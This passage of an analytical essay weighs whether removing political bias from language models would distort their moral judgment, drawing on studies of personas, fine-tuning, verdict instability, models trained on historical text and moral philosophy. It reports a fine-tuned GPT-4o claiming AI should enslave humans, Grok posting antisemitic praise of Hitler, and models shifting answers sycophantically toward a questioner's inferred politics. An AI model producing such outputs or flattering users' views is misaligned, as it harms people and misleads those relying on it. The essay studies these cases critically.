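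Giving a model a persona is also a poor substitute for removing its political lean, because the model keeps whatever judgment it uses without the persona. It is imitating a kind of person and may exaggerate what such people think. The conservative personas rated loyalty, authority and purity higher, and the liberal ones rated care and fairness higher. Psychologists would predict this, so the models may simply have reproduced familiar patterns.

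Yu and colleagues avoid the problem of role-playing by looking at activations. They found that the directions for moral foundations form during pretraining and that later training selectively changes them. They also broke the broad directions into narrower features, and adjusting these altered the model's moral answers too. Ordinary assistant training therefore affects the structures a model uses for moral answers. Training for political balance might also affect them, but the study did not include any.

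The evidence makes it plausible that changing a model's politics would change some of its moral judgments. It does not show that the changes would be large, bad, or unavoidable.

### Narrow changes with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of its training data. In early 2025 a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave essentially none.

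This shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's apparent values. But when the team used the same flawed code and had the user request it for a security class, the broad effect disappeared. The original model had apparently learned about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and not just how to write bad code. Unlike sabotaged code, an essay that fairly presents both sides of the death penalty does not suggest a malicious author. OpenAI researchers later found that a small amount of training on good examples largely reversed the damage from training on bad code.

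The control condition suggests that the reasons for balance implied by training examples may matter, although nobody appears to have tested this for political balance. If a model generalizes from those reasons, an answer that ends "people weigh these risks differently, so I'll leave the verdict to you" teaches it to stay neutral out of respect for the reader. Ending with "neither view is better than the other" implies instead that moral questions have no better or worse answers, which seems more likely to affect what the model concludes about slavery.

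Grok's behavior in July 2025 is a more dramatic case but weaker evidence. Elon Musk had complained that the chatbot repeated the views of mainstream media. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on Fisher and colleagues' work, lists this among individual instances of political bias, along with Gemini's pictures of female popes.

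xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction. A few days later it blamed a code change, separate from the language model itself, that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back older instructions. Some of these encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct. Others encouraged it to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which included extremist ones.

If that account is right, a change in instructions was enough to produce appalling moral output from a model whose weights stayed the same, so instructions aren't harmless just because they are reversible. The episode is much weaker evidence about the effects of equalizing stances, because several instructions changed at once, the explanation comes from the company responsible, and the instructions encouraged offense against one side instead of balance between two. No one showed that Grok's underlying judgment had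 changed, and copying the tone of antisemitic posts could explain much of what it wrote.

### How large a shift would have to be

Language models' moral verdicts vary even when the model is unchanged, so a before-and-after comparison needs a measure of this ordinary variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit, then changed how they presented the disputes while keeping the moral conflict the same.

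| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same question again | Models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of cases |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% of verdicts changed |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% of verdicts changed |
| The format of the task | Verdicts from two structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time |

If 7% of a model's verdicts change after debiasing, debiasing may not be the cause, because a model also reverses some verdicts when it is asked the same questions again. Suppose a model normally reverses itself on 8% of 1,000 disputes. If it reverses itself on 10% after debiasing, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could explain it. A rise to 15% would be about five standard errors and would need another explanation. The researcher must also keep the wording and format fixed, since changing the format alone could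 alter far more verdicts than debiasing does.

However, averages can hide the most important changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. If a model normally condemns slavery every time, even a few evasive verdicts in 100 attempts would deserve attention. In ambiguous disputes, whether most changes go in the same direction is more informative than how many there are. If 90 verdicts change and 80 of them become harsher, random variation is unlikely to be the cause.

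A verdict can also stay the same while the judgment behind it gets worse. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added context. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some described suffering vividly, and some replaced a stranger with a relative. Most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule. How strictly a model kept the rules before context was added did not predict how much it shifted.

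Two models can thus give the same verdicts in the basic cases but respond differently to new considerations. Sauter and Schirmer also found a direction in the models' activations that raises or lowers this sensitivity. An intervention meant to balance a model's politics could accidentally lower it, and a test that counted only verdicts might miss the change. More sensitivity is not always better, since a model should not judge someone's suffering to be worse just because it is described more vividly. A good test would use considerations that clearly ought to matter, such as the chance that a condemned prisoner is innocent.

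### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have reduced a model's political lean and measured its moral judgment before and after. Researchers could do this with an open model. They could make several copies, leave one unchanged, instruct another to be even-handed, and steer a third's activations away from its political lean. They could fine-tune two more copies on balanced political answers. The answers for one copy would explain that the author is leaving the verdict to the reader, and the answers for the other would say that neither side is better.

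Researchers would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned on balanced answers about nonpolitical choices, such as whether to live in a city or the country. Any fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways, and learning to present both sides might make it evasive about everything. If this copy changed as much as the political ones, the cause would be the fine-tuning or the two-sided style, not the removal of a political lean.

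The researchers would then ask each copy moral questions on topics absent from its training. Some should have clear answers, such as whether it is wrong to buy a human being. Others should be ambiguous, and some should vary one relevant fact, such as raising the risk of executing an innocent person from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The researchers would ask each question in two versions, one phrased as an ordinary user would ask it and one requesting that the model reason to a verdict, and repeat each version many times without changing the wording. They should also include tasks that depend on a moral verdict without asking for one, such as choosing between two prison policies, because a model could learn to sound neutral whenever it recognizes a moral question.

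If a copy became more reticent with ordinary users but still gave the same verdicts on request and responded to the risk of executing an innocent person, the training would have changed its answers and left its judgments largely alone. If it also became less willing to condemn buying a human being, or stopped responding to that risk, the result would support the critics. The copy might instead change its mind about ambiguous cases while staying consistent, well informed and responsive to reasons. The experiment would then show that its judgment had changed, but not whether it had become worse.

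## The argument that equalizing stances would undo moral progress

To argue that equalizing stances would make a model's moral judgment worse, and not just different, critics appeal to history. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some past moral changes, such as the abolition of slavery, were improvements and not only changes.
2. While people still disputed these changes, the disputes divided political factions.
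3. A rule that gives equal standing to both sides of whatever divides factions would have put the two sides of those disputes level.
4. Some of the leans in today's models resemble the views that turned out to be right.
5. Equalizing stances now would therefore treat some moral progress as partisanship.

Almost everyone accepts that abolishing slavery was an improvement. But the argument's conclusion depends on the claim that the current political leanings of AI models also reflect moral progress, which is much harder to support.

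### A model trained on text up to 1858

Suppose a developer in 1858 has trained a model on everything printed in English so far, and the model condemns slavery in 70% of its answers and defends it in the other 30%. Because slavery divides the parties, the developer equalizes the model's stances. A juror in Ohio then asks whether it is wrong to shelter someone who has escaped from slavery. The model would probably have answered no before the change, but now it is equally likely to answer yes.

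Politicians argued about this kind of neutrality in the same year. Stephen Douglas, defending his seat in the US Senate, wanted the settlers of each territory to decide whether to allow slavery, and said he did not care which way they voted. His opponent, Abraham Lincoln, replied that only someone who sees nothing wrong with slavery could say this.

But the example depends on its invented 70% figure. If the model had condemned slavery in only 30% of its answers, equalizing would have raised that to 50%, which would have helped the abolitionist cause. Equalizing sets back a moral insight only if the model already favors it more than half the time. A model trained on text published in 1858 might not have favored abolition that often. Slaveholders published a great deal, while most Southern states had at some point made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read.

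The division between the parties was also a poor guide to the moral question. In 1858 the Republicans wanted to keep slavery out of the territories, not to abolish it where it existed. A rule that balanced the two parties would have given equal weight to banning slavery in Kansas and allowing it there, and no weight to freeing all enslaved people at once. Lincoln himself told a crowd in Charleston, Illinois, that he did not favor letting Black people vote, serve on juries or marry white people. A model that adopted all of the better party's positions could still have been badly wrong about racial equality.

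### Real models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to train models only on historical text, which gives some idea of what an 1858 model would be like. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several in *A Language Model from 1913*. The closest to an 1858 model is TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. It scored 22% on a hard science test and 26% on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, where guessing would score about 25%, so its opinion of slavery would tell us little. That opinion would also be British, and Britain had abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s.

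A more capable model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from English text published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) adapted twelve unfinished sentences on moral topics from old survey questions and had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete them. The models' completions took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completions defended the death penalty for murderers on the ground that their crime is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished", and called interracial marriage unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

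The comparison overstates how far apart the two models are in general, because the researchers looked for contested topics. They also sampled each model many times and picked one completion to represent it, usually one that took the model's most common position. Talkie's completions were split on euthanasia and spanking, and GPT-5.5 often took no side until the researchers forced it to choose.

The positions talkie takes also do not represent public opinion in 1930. The researchers compared them with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight of the topics and found agreement on only five. The polls came later than the text, and the people who wrote and published in 1930 were not typical of the population.

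The two models also differ in size and training, so the date of the text may not explain every difference. A fairer test is possible because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a second model with the same design and amount of training computation, made for comparing old and modern models. Some later knowledge has also leaked into talkie. Luo and colleagues note that it can name the US president of 1936. This leak would probably make its moral views look more modern than its sources.

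Other models trained on old text have also picked up the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When the researchers gave a small one the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model made up population statistics about foreign Jews, but it produced an ordinary birth notice when given a neutral opening from a news report. These are single samples, but they suggest that a model's prejudice can remain hidden until a prompt raises the topic.

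No one appears to have published a test of these models on slavery. Still, talkie is a difficult case for critics of equalizing. If a developer in 1930 had given equal standing to both sides on interracial marriage, this would have corrected half of talkie's learned bias and moved the model toward the view that nearly all Americans now hold.

Talkie's answers were also inconsistent in a way that people could notice without knowing how history turned out. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people each talk with one of the two models, and those who got talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments of particular groups. Rawls would expect reflection to begin with a conflict like this. Equalizing talkie's stances would not have resolved the conflict, because a model that is evenly split on interracial marriage still does not apply the principle of equality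 it endorses.

### How opinion on marriage changed

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about interracial marriage since 1958, when only 4% approved. In 1991, more people approved than disapproved for the first time, by 48% to 42%, and by 2021 approval had reached 94%. Gallup's polling on legal recognition of same-sex marriage covers a shorter period and shows a wider partisan divide.

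| Support for legal same-sex marriage | 1996 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% | 70% | 68% |
| Democrats | 33% | 83% | 88% |
| Republicans | 16% | 55% | 41% |

The rerun of *The Washington Post*'s test kept a question only if each side's answer had at least 30% support in its own party. That filter would have dropped interracial marriage in 1958, when overall approval was 4%, too low for either party to have had 30% in favor. It would also have dropped the question in 2021, when almost nobody still disapproved. A rule that balances only the questions that divide the parties might therefore have applied to interracial marriage for some of the years in between, or never, if opinion in both parties moved together.

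Disputes over moral progress do not always divide political factions. In the early years, nearly everyone may agree on the wrong answer, and a rule that applies only when parties disagree then has no effect. A stricter rule that gave equal standing to every position with any following would have helped interracial couples in 1958, because it would have given a view held by 4% of people the same standing as the majority view.

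Same-sex marriage suits the argument better. In 1996 only a third of Democrats supported it, just enough for the issue to pass the filter, and it would pass easily today because most Republicans oppose it again. If legal recognition was moral progress, a developer who equalizes stances in 2026 would be giving that progress and its reversal equal standing. Many Republicans would deny that it was progress, and polls can't settle the disagreement. Rising support shows only that opinion changed. Support among Republicans has since fallen by 14 points, and neither side has treated the fall as a discovery about marriage.

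### Huemer's case that the trend reflects moral truth

People often assume that morals are getting worse. Before talking to the old model, participants in the talkie experiment thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. The conversations lowered their opinion of the past enough to remove the difference.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history shows great moral improvement, and that this is evidence for moral realism. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that societies have been moving toward liberalism for centuries because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that regards people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence, rather than the politics of the American left. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal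 in this sense, he says, and presumably most Democrats and Republicans are too.

His data cover many issues. He cites estimates that killings account for 10–30% of all deaths in societies without a state. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments tortured suspects and executed people for stealing cabbages. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. He also cites women gaining the vote, the end of racial segregation laws and the collapse of the colonial empires.

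Huemer argues that neither genes nor culture explains all this. Genes change too slowly to explain, for example, the end of American segregation laws in the 1960s. Culture explains why a child born today learns that slavery is wrong, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Each change could have a separate explanation, such as industry making slavery less profitable, but then it would be a coincidence that other causes were spreading democracy and making war seem less glorious at around the same time.

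His own explanation starts from the assumption that people have some ability, however weak, to recognize moral truths by thinking about them. Emotion, self-interest and upbringing pull most people away from these truths, but some are slightly less biased than their neighbors and recognize a little more, though rarely everything. John Locke, for example, argued in the 17th century for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers like him tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they win others over. The next generation starts from these improved views and can recognize errors that remain.

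If Huemer is right, the trend's direction is evidence about who is right in a current dispute, which counts in favor of a model that leans with the trend. But the trend he describes does not match the lean that researchers find in today's models. It has no bearing on who pays for a tariff. It does not clearly favor either side on abortion, because both appeal to dignity, one to the woman's and the other to the fetus's. Nor does it clearly favor a side on gun control, which uses coercion to prevent violence, because his liberalism opposes both gratuitous coercion and gratuitous violence.

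The death penalty is the best candidate for a case where equalizing stances would undo moral progress, since Huemer counts the decline of executions as progress. But governments were wrong to execute people for theft, and that does not show that they are wrong to execute murderers. Huemer does not claim to know the complete moral truth, but he is confident that we should not hold slaves, torture suspects to get confessions or attack people to take their land. An even-handed model has little reason to treat any of these questions as open.

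### Other explanations of the trend

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truths. His account starts much earlier than Huemer's. He argues that nomadic hunter-gatherers were fairly egalitarian within their own groups, at least among men, because the majority banded together to stop anyone from dominating them. Farming made larger populations possible, and these needed rulers and armies. Hierarchical societies then conquered or absorbed the egalitarian ones, but most people in the hierarchical societies still disliked being bullied and resisted when they could.

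One success encouraged others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. As governments got better at suppressing violence, people also became more sensitive to it and found it easier to empathize with outsiders.

This is a good answer to Huemer's point about coincidences. People do not want others to own them, conquer them or rule them without a say, so a single motive can explain several of the changes. Cofnas also shows that some of Huemer's data can be explained without a change in values. For example, the American murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, although Americans already disapproved of murder.

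Cofnas argues that empathy led people with nothing to gain to campaign against slavery, and notes that abolitionists got results by distributing drawings of the conditions on slave ships. A moral realist could reply that empathy is one way people perceive moral truth. Cofnas answers that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate, so we can explain it without supposing that it detects moral truth.

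Jeroen Hopster, another philosopher, emphasizes contact between societies more. As Cofnas summarizes his view, countries trade goods and ideas, go through the same world wars and adopt similar ways of life, so their values converge too. The coincidence is less surprising because their changes were never independent. Hopster thinks it is partly an accident that the shared culture is currently liberal. Cofnas disagrees because he thinks the pressure toward liberalism comes from inside every society.

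The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, prefers wealth as the explanation. Richer countries have more liberal values, and when a country suddenly gets richer its values shift too. He also argues that real learning would not look like a steady trend. Suppose a rational person is 60% confident that the death penalty is wrong, and expects a new argument to move that to either 90% or 30%. The two outcomes must be equally likely, because

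0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

If a rational learner expects to become more confident in a belief on average, they should already be more confident in it now. Changes in their beliefs should therefore be unpredictable, whereas moral opinion has moved in one direction for centuries.

The point about learning is less damaging than it looks, because Huemer thinks people start out heavily biased, rather than as ideal reasoners, and overcome their biases slowly, which would produce a steady trend. The evidence about wealth is a bigger problem for him. He had objected to the idea that security makes people liberal, on the grounds that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. Hanson points out that patterns between countries often don't hold within them. For example, rich countries have far fewer children per family than poor ones, even when rich and poor people in the same country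 have about the same number.

Huemer invites antirealists to find a better explanation, and these critics have found several that are at least as good as his. None of these explanations refutes moral realism, as Cofnas says. But if self-interest, contact and wealth would have produced the trend anyway, the trend is weak evidence that its direction is correct, and following it does little to support a model's moral judgments.

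### What survives if moral realism is false

The claim that abolition was an improvement does not depend on Huemer's argument. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has undermined the case for moral truths that are independent of what anyone wants. But he thinks Cofnas's history supports a different kind of realism, in which moral truths are about what serves people's own ends in the long run. Enslaved people are better off free, and oppressors may also be better off without a system that provokes revolt and needs constant force to maintain. On this view, a society that abolishes slavery has learned something, even if it learned it through conflict.

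One difficulty is that some victims can't make trouble for anyone. If slaveholders could easily have kept their power forever, their self-interest would have given them no reason to stop, but slavery would have been just as cruel. Arvan counts empathy among the ends a person may have, but this gives a reason to stop only to oppressors who feel empathy.

Anti-realists who reject even this can still call abolition an improvement by the standards of reflective moral judgment, since the defense of slavery depended on self-interest and on falsehoods about Black people.

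The premise that some moral changes were improvements holds on almost any theory of ethics. Without Huemer's theory, however, critics of equalizing can't infer that a side is right because history is currently moving toward it. They have to defend each of a model's leans separately.

### Whether today's leans resemble past progress

In the early 20th century many educated people, including scientists, social reformers and university presidents, supported eugenics as an advanced and humane cause. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Virginia's law for sterilizing people whom the state considered "feeble-minded". Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, and Louis Brandeis, a hero of progressives, joined it. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic. More than 30 states passed such laws, and doctors sterilized over 60,000 Americans under them.

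A model trained on the educated writing of 1927 might well have favored eugenic sterilization. Its developer could have defended that lean with the argument now used against equalizing: reformers support this, reformers were right about slavery, and balance would give equal standing to religious prejudice. Equalizing the model's stances would have improved it, although doing the same to an antislavery model in 1858 would have made that model worse. A developer at the time could not have told the two cases apart by asking which side thought of itself as progressive.

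People easily forget eugenics when they list the great moral reforms, because they remember failed causes as errors rather than as reforms. Suppose reformers promoted 20 causes, and later generations adopted 12 and abandoned 8. Someone who looks back only at the 12 will conclude that reformers are always right, though those later generations judged them right only 60% of the time. Even that figure may be too high, since those generations grew up with the results of the 12 successful causes and learned to approve of them.

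The written record has a similar gap. Huemer says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. If Cofnas is right about hunter-gatherers, there was an enormous move away from liberalism when farming societies replaced them, but it began thousands of years before writing existed. There are also recorded cases, such as the American South, where Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War and states took the vote away from most of them from the 1890s. White Southerners described this as restoring good government.

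This is no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong. We can check that judgment against the facts and arguments, and it holds up regardless of who won the war. But we have to check a current view the same way before we can say it resembles opposition to slavery, because history doesn't show whether that view is right.

Moral progress has also come from several political directions. Many abolitionists were evangelical Christians who thought slavery was a sin and appealed to God's authority as well as to the suffering of the enslaved. About 80% of House Republicans voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but only about 60% of House Democrats did, because most Southern Democrats opposed it. Catholics led much of the resistance to eugenics. In the 1930s, some of Britain's best-known socialists praised Soviet collective farming, which helped cause a famine that killed millions, while many conservatives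 condemned the Soviet system. A model that had consistently leaned left or right over the past two centuries would have been wrong about some of these issues.

Critics of equalizing could argue more cautiously that, even if nobody can say which of a model's leans are like opposition to slavery, equalizing all of them risks a terrible loss if even one in ten is. But one in ten might equally be like support for eugenics, in which case leaving the model alone also risks a terrible loss. The possibility of a great error is a reason to examine each lean carefully, but not a reason to prefer the leans the model already has.

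An opponent of the death penalty might say that it resembles slavery because the state treats a person's life as disposable and the victims of wrongful convictions have little political power. A supporter might say that the resemblance is superficial because a murderer has done something to deserve punishment and an enslaved person had not. To decide between them, we have to ask whether anyone can deserve death and how many innocent people a state may risk executing. People were already debating those questions, and anyone who can answer them doesn't need the comparison with slavery.

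The history does support the more limited conclusion that a developer who equalizes every stance that divides the parties will sooner or later equalize one that deserved to win. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it doesn't support any particular lean in GPT-5.5 or Claude.

### Whether withholding a verdict is harmless

Defenders of neutral answers can reply that nobody is asking a model to deny moral truths. In 1858, a model that gave neutral answers would have presented the arguments to the Ohio juror without giving its own verdict.

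A model that fairly set out the case against slavery, in the words of people who had escaped from it, would have been an improvement for many readers of the time, because they had never seen that case. Southern authorities suppressed abolitionist writing, and in 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned sacks of it taken from the post office. The drawings of slave ships also suggest that facts can persuade readers without a stated moral judgment. A neutral answer could include an honest account of how traders separated children from their parents, which would tend to turn readers against slavery.

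Giving space to a bad moral view may also do less harm than people fear. In the talkie experiment, participants read the model's opinions on race and the role of women, and most who commented said their core values had not changed. Several said the conversation made them think about how much less freedom people used to have. However, the researchers asked them only minutes later. The participants also knew that the opinions came from old text, while a user who reads a balanced answer about a current dispute has no such warning.

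Withholding a position still has drawbacks. When a model gives two sides equal space, readers may infer that the arguments are about equally good. In 1858, a reader with no strong opinion could have concluded from a balanced answer that slavery was a matter of taste or local custom, which was close to what Douglas wanted voters to think. Fisher and colleagues also pointed out that taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, and they remained enslaved each year that undecided people stayed undecided.

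How much equalizing stances would hinder moral progress depends on how much people rely on models for moral guidance. On Huemer's account, societies improve because a few people who see an error say so and persuade others. A model that withholds its verdict doesn't stop them. But if millions of people put their moral questions to a few models instead of to each other, reformers will have a smaller audience, and the models' withheld verdicts and mistaken ones will both matter more. If those millions had asked a model about sterilization in 1927, a confident verdict might have shut out Butler's side of the argument, which a balanced answer would have left open.

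A developer can reduce this harm by treating fewer questions as contested. OpenAI's rules, for example, require a plain answer on slavery, and a developer in 1858 could have required one too if it had been willing to offend half the country. When a developer does withhold a verdict, it can at least have the model include the facts that one side would prefer to leave out and explain that equal space does not mean equal merit. The juror would then know what happens to people whom the courts send back, but would still have to decide whether to convict.

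## Whether the origin of the lean discredits it

Defenders of removing political bias think that a lean's origin is a reason to distrust it. Suppose a model argues against the death penalty. It has never sat on a jury or met a victim's family. If the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers had held the opposite view, the model would probably argue for executions just as fluently. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth:

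1. A model's stances on disputed moral questions come from who wrote its training text, who rated its answers and what its developer feared.
2. None of these has any connection with moral truth.
3. A stance whose causes have no connection with the truth deserves no trust.
4. The model's stances on disputed moral questions therefore deserve no trust.

If the argument works, removing the lean would improve the model's moral judgment, much as recalibrating a scale that always reads two kilos heavy improves every weighing. Someone who opposes the death penalty can accept the argument, because it does not imply that the model's conclusion is false. Anti-realists can accept it too, if they replace "moral truth" with whatever views would survive reflection.

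### The proposed causes

The best-documented cause of the lean is the training text. Ceron and colleagues found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. They also checked the news outlets in three of the pretraining collections and found an imbalance in the same direction. The policy stances in the collections were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers chose model families whose data mostly did not overlap. So the lean in the text is probably not one company's doing. People often attribute it to educated writers, which is plausible, but the study did not identify who wrote the documents.

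Raters and developers are another possible source of the lean. Many leading American AI companies are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most people vote Democratic, and it is hard to notice a slant that all your colleagues share. No study appears to have recorded raters' politics and traced their effect on a model, but there is evidence that training after pretraining can add favoritism. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. After Alibaba's further training, its Qwen model favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. Further training moved the three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models toward it. With only seven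 companies, a pattern this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight.

Favoritism between countries may have a different source from a left-right lean. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already had a left-right lean, and that fine-tuning mainly made that lean stronger. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for biases in general. The pretrained version of Olmo 3 scored 17.8% on the study's measure, and the first round of fine-tuning roughly doubled that.

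Companies also train assistants to be kind and to avoid harm. In the United States these qualities are somewhat associated with the left, while an assistant has little use for courage or piety, which are more associated with the right. Neuman and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally strengthened models' liberal lean, which fits this explanation, but fine-tuning changes many things at once.

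Caution about bigotry may also spread to ordinary conservative views. On the web, racist abuse often appears next to support for conservative politicians, so a model trained to avoid the abuse might learn to avoid the politics too. Nobody seems to have isolated this effect, but *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it might look like. When asked for the same kind of attack on two religions, GPT-5.5 listed ten ways in which Christianity had done harm, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticize particular practices instead. A developer could defend some difference because Muslims are a vulnerable minority in many countries, but that would justify care about Muslims as people, not milder criticism of Islamic doctrines.

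Deference to experts would produce left-coded answers on climate change and, at present, on tariffs. An international outlook would do the same on healthcare, because conservatives in many rich countries accept public health insurance. But an international outlook can't be the whole explanation, because models still mostly favored left-leaning policies when Ceron and colleagues tested them on statements from voter guides in seven European countries.

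Some of the measured lean may also come from models guessing who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the questioner's stated identity, from openly Democratic to openly Republican. Every model's answers moved toward the questioner's side. When the questioner was introduced as an academic with no stated politics, the answers were close to those given to a researcher from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

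Some of these causes are connected with truth. Deferring to experts is usually a good way to get facts right, and a model with the right facts about deterrence can better judge the death penalty. Training against harm is a moral choice that a company can defend with reasons. But a guess about the questioner's politics and a company's fear of bad publicity have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. Two left-coded answers from the same model can therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

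### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a political lean could appear without the influence of raters' politics or companies' caution. They began with three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Those preferences mixed helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so any of the three could have caused the lean.

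The team then trained its own reward models on truth alone, using three sizes of Pythia, an open base model. It trained each size separately on each of four collections of true and false statements, which covered obvious everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia, and questions designed to elicit falsehoods. The team removed the little political content it found, about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

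One reading is that the left is correct more often, so a model that learns to recognize truth will favor it. The other is that the models learned something that merely accompanies truth in these collections, such as a style of writing. Fulay and colleagues tested the second reading with a much simpler model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which other AI models had written, but not for the other three collections. Simple wording therefore doesn't explain most of the result, but a subtler association might. If people who write carefully about science also tend to write left-leaning opinions, a base model could learn to associate the two, and training on science would then raise the scores of both.

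The results by topic count against the first reading, that truth explains the lean. If it did, we would expect the lean to be especially strong where the evidence is clearest. Yet in the truth-trained models, climate change added no measurable lean of its own, while labor unions added the most. On the death penalty, the models scored the right's statements higher, but a collection of science questions can't show that executions are just. The left-leaning scores on other questions of value deserve the same skepticism.

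The political statements were also written by an AI model, GPT-3.5, which may have given one side's statements a more factual tone. No later study appears to have settled which reading is correct. Researchers could try to settle it by training one reward model on facts that are awkward for the left and another on equally well-established facts that are awkward for the right. If both models leaned left, the cause would have to be something other than which side the facts favor.

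### Holding one party's whole package

A model's pattern of stances might be suspicious even if nobody could trace its causes. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Joshi, 2020) lists nine claims that divide Americans, including claims about abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes. Most have little to do with one another. Wanting stricter gun laws, for example, doesn't commit someone to supporting a higher minimum wage. Yet in a survey of 406 people, political identity predicted the answers to all nine, with correlations of about 0.48 to 0.58. For comparison, height and weight correlate at around 0.4 among male college students.

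If one side is right about all nine, the other side is wrong about all nine, and Joshi argues that ignorance can't explain being wrong that consistently. Members of the public taking a hard physics exam with two options per question would guess, and get about half the answers right. They would get nearly all of them wrong only if something steered them toward false answers. A single mistake can do that when the questions are connected, as when an engineer planning a moon landing uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and gets every later calculation wrong. But it is hard to think of one that would make someone wrong about both guns and wages. Joshi thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything and that people pick up their party's package of views through loyalty or one-sided information. People who hold the whole package should therefore become less confident, or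 look for issues on which the other side is right.

Joshi thinks the most promising reply is based on moral foundations. Liberals could say that loyalty, authority and purity mislead conservatives, though only on the issues where the parties disagree. Conservatives could answer that liberals miss the truths those concerns reveal. But Joshi doubts the evidence that the two sides differ so much. The standard questionnaire measures purity partly by asking about chastity, which conservatives value, and may overlook liberals who feel similarly about nature or wasted food.

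Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, disputes the idea that clusters are suspicious at all. He imagines many people who think for themselves and have a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions. Any one of them is very unlikely to get everything right:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

But every other particular set of ten answers is even less likely, so in a large population the most common set will be the correct one. Other people copy a leader's answers and form a second cluster. Their leader was also right about 60% of the time, so they are not drawn to falsehood. Someone who learns that they are at the center of one of the two clusters should raise their confidence that all ten of their answers are right from 0.6% to about 50%.

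Hedden's model gives a partisan less support than this suggests. On each question that divides the clusters, a member with no other evidence should drop from 60% confidence to about 50%. He adds that direct evidence, such as evidence of how a minimum wage affects employment, can justify favoring one side. So on both Joshi's and Hedden's accounts, a partisan still needs reasons that bear on the particular issue.

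The same is true of a language model, which resembles the people who copy more than those who think for themselves. But models do not hold every view in the package. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested favored the right on taxes, and the models that Ceron and colleagues tested had little preference on law and order. The more mixed a set of views is, the weaker Joshi's argument becomes. The argument would apply differently if one trained concern, such as avoiding harm, shaped many of a model's stances. The issues would then be connected inside the model, and a mistake about harm would affect many of its answers, like the engineer's mistake about gravity.

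### The politics of philosophers

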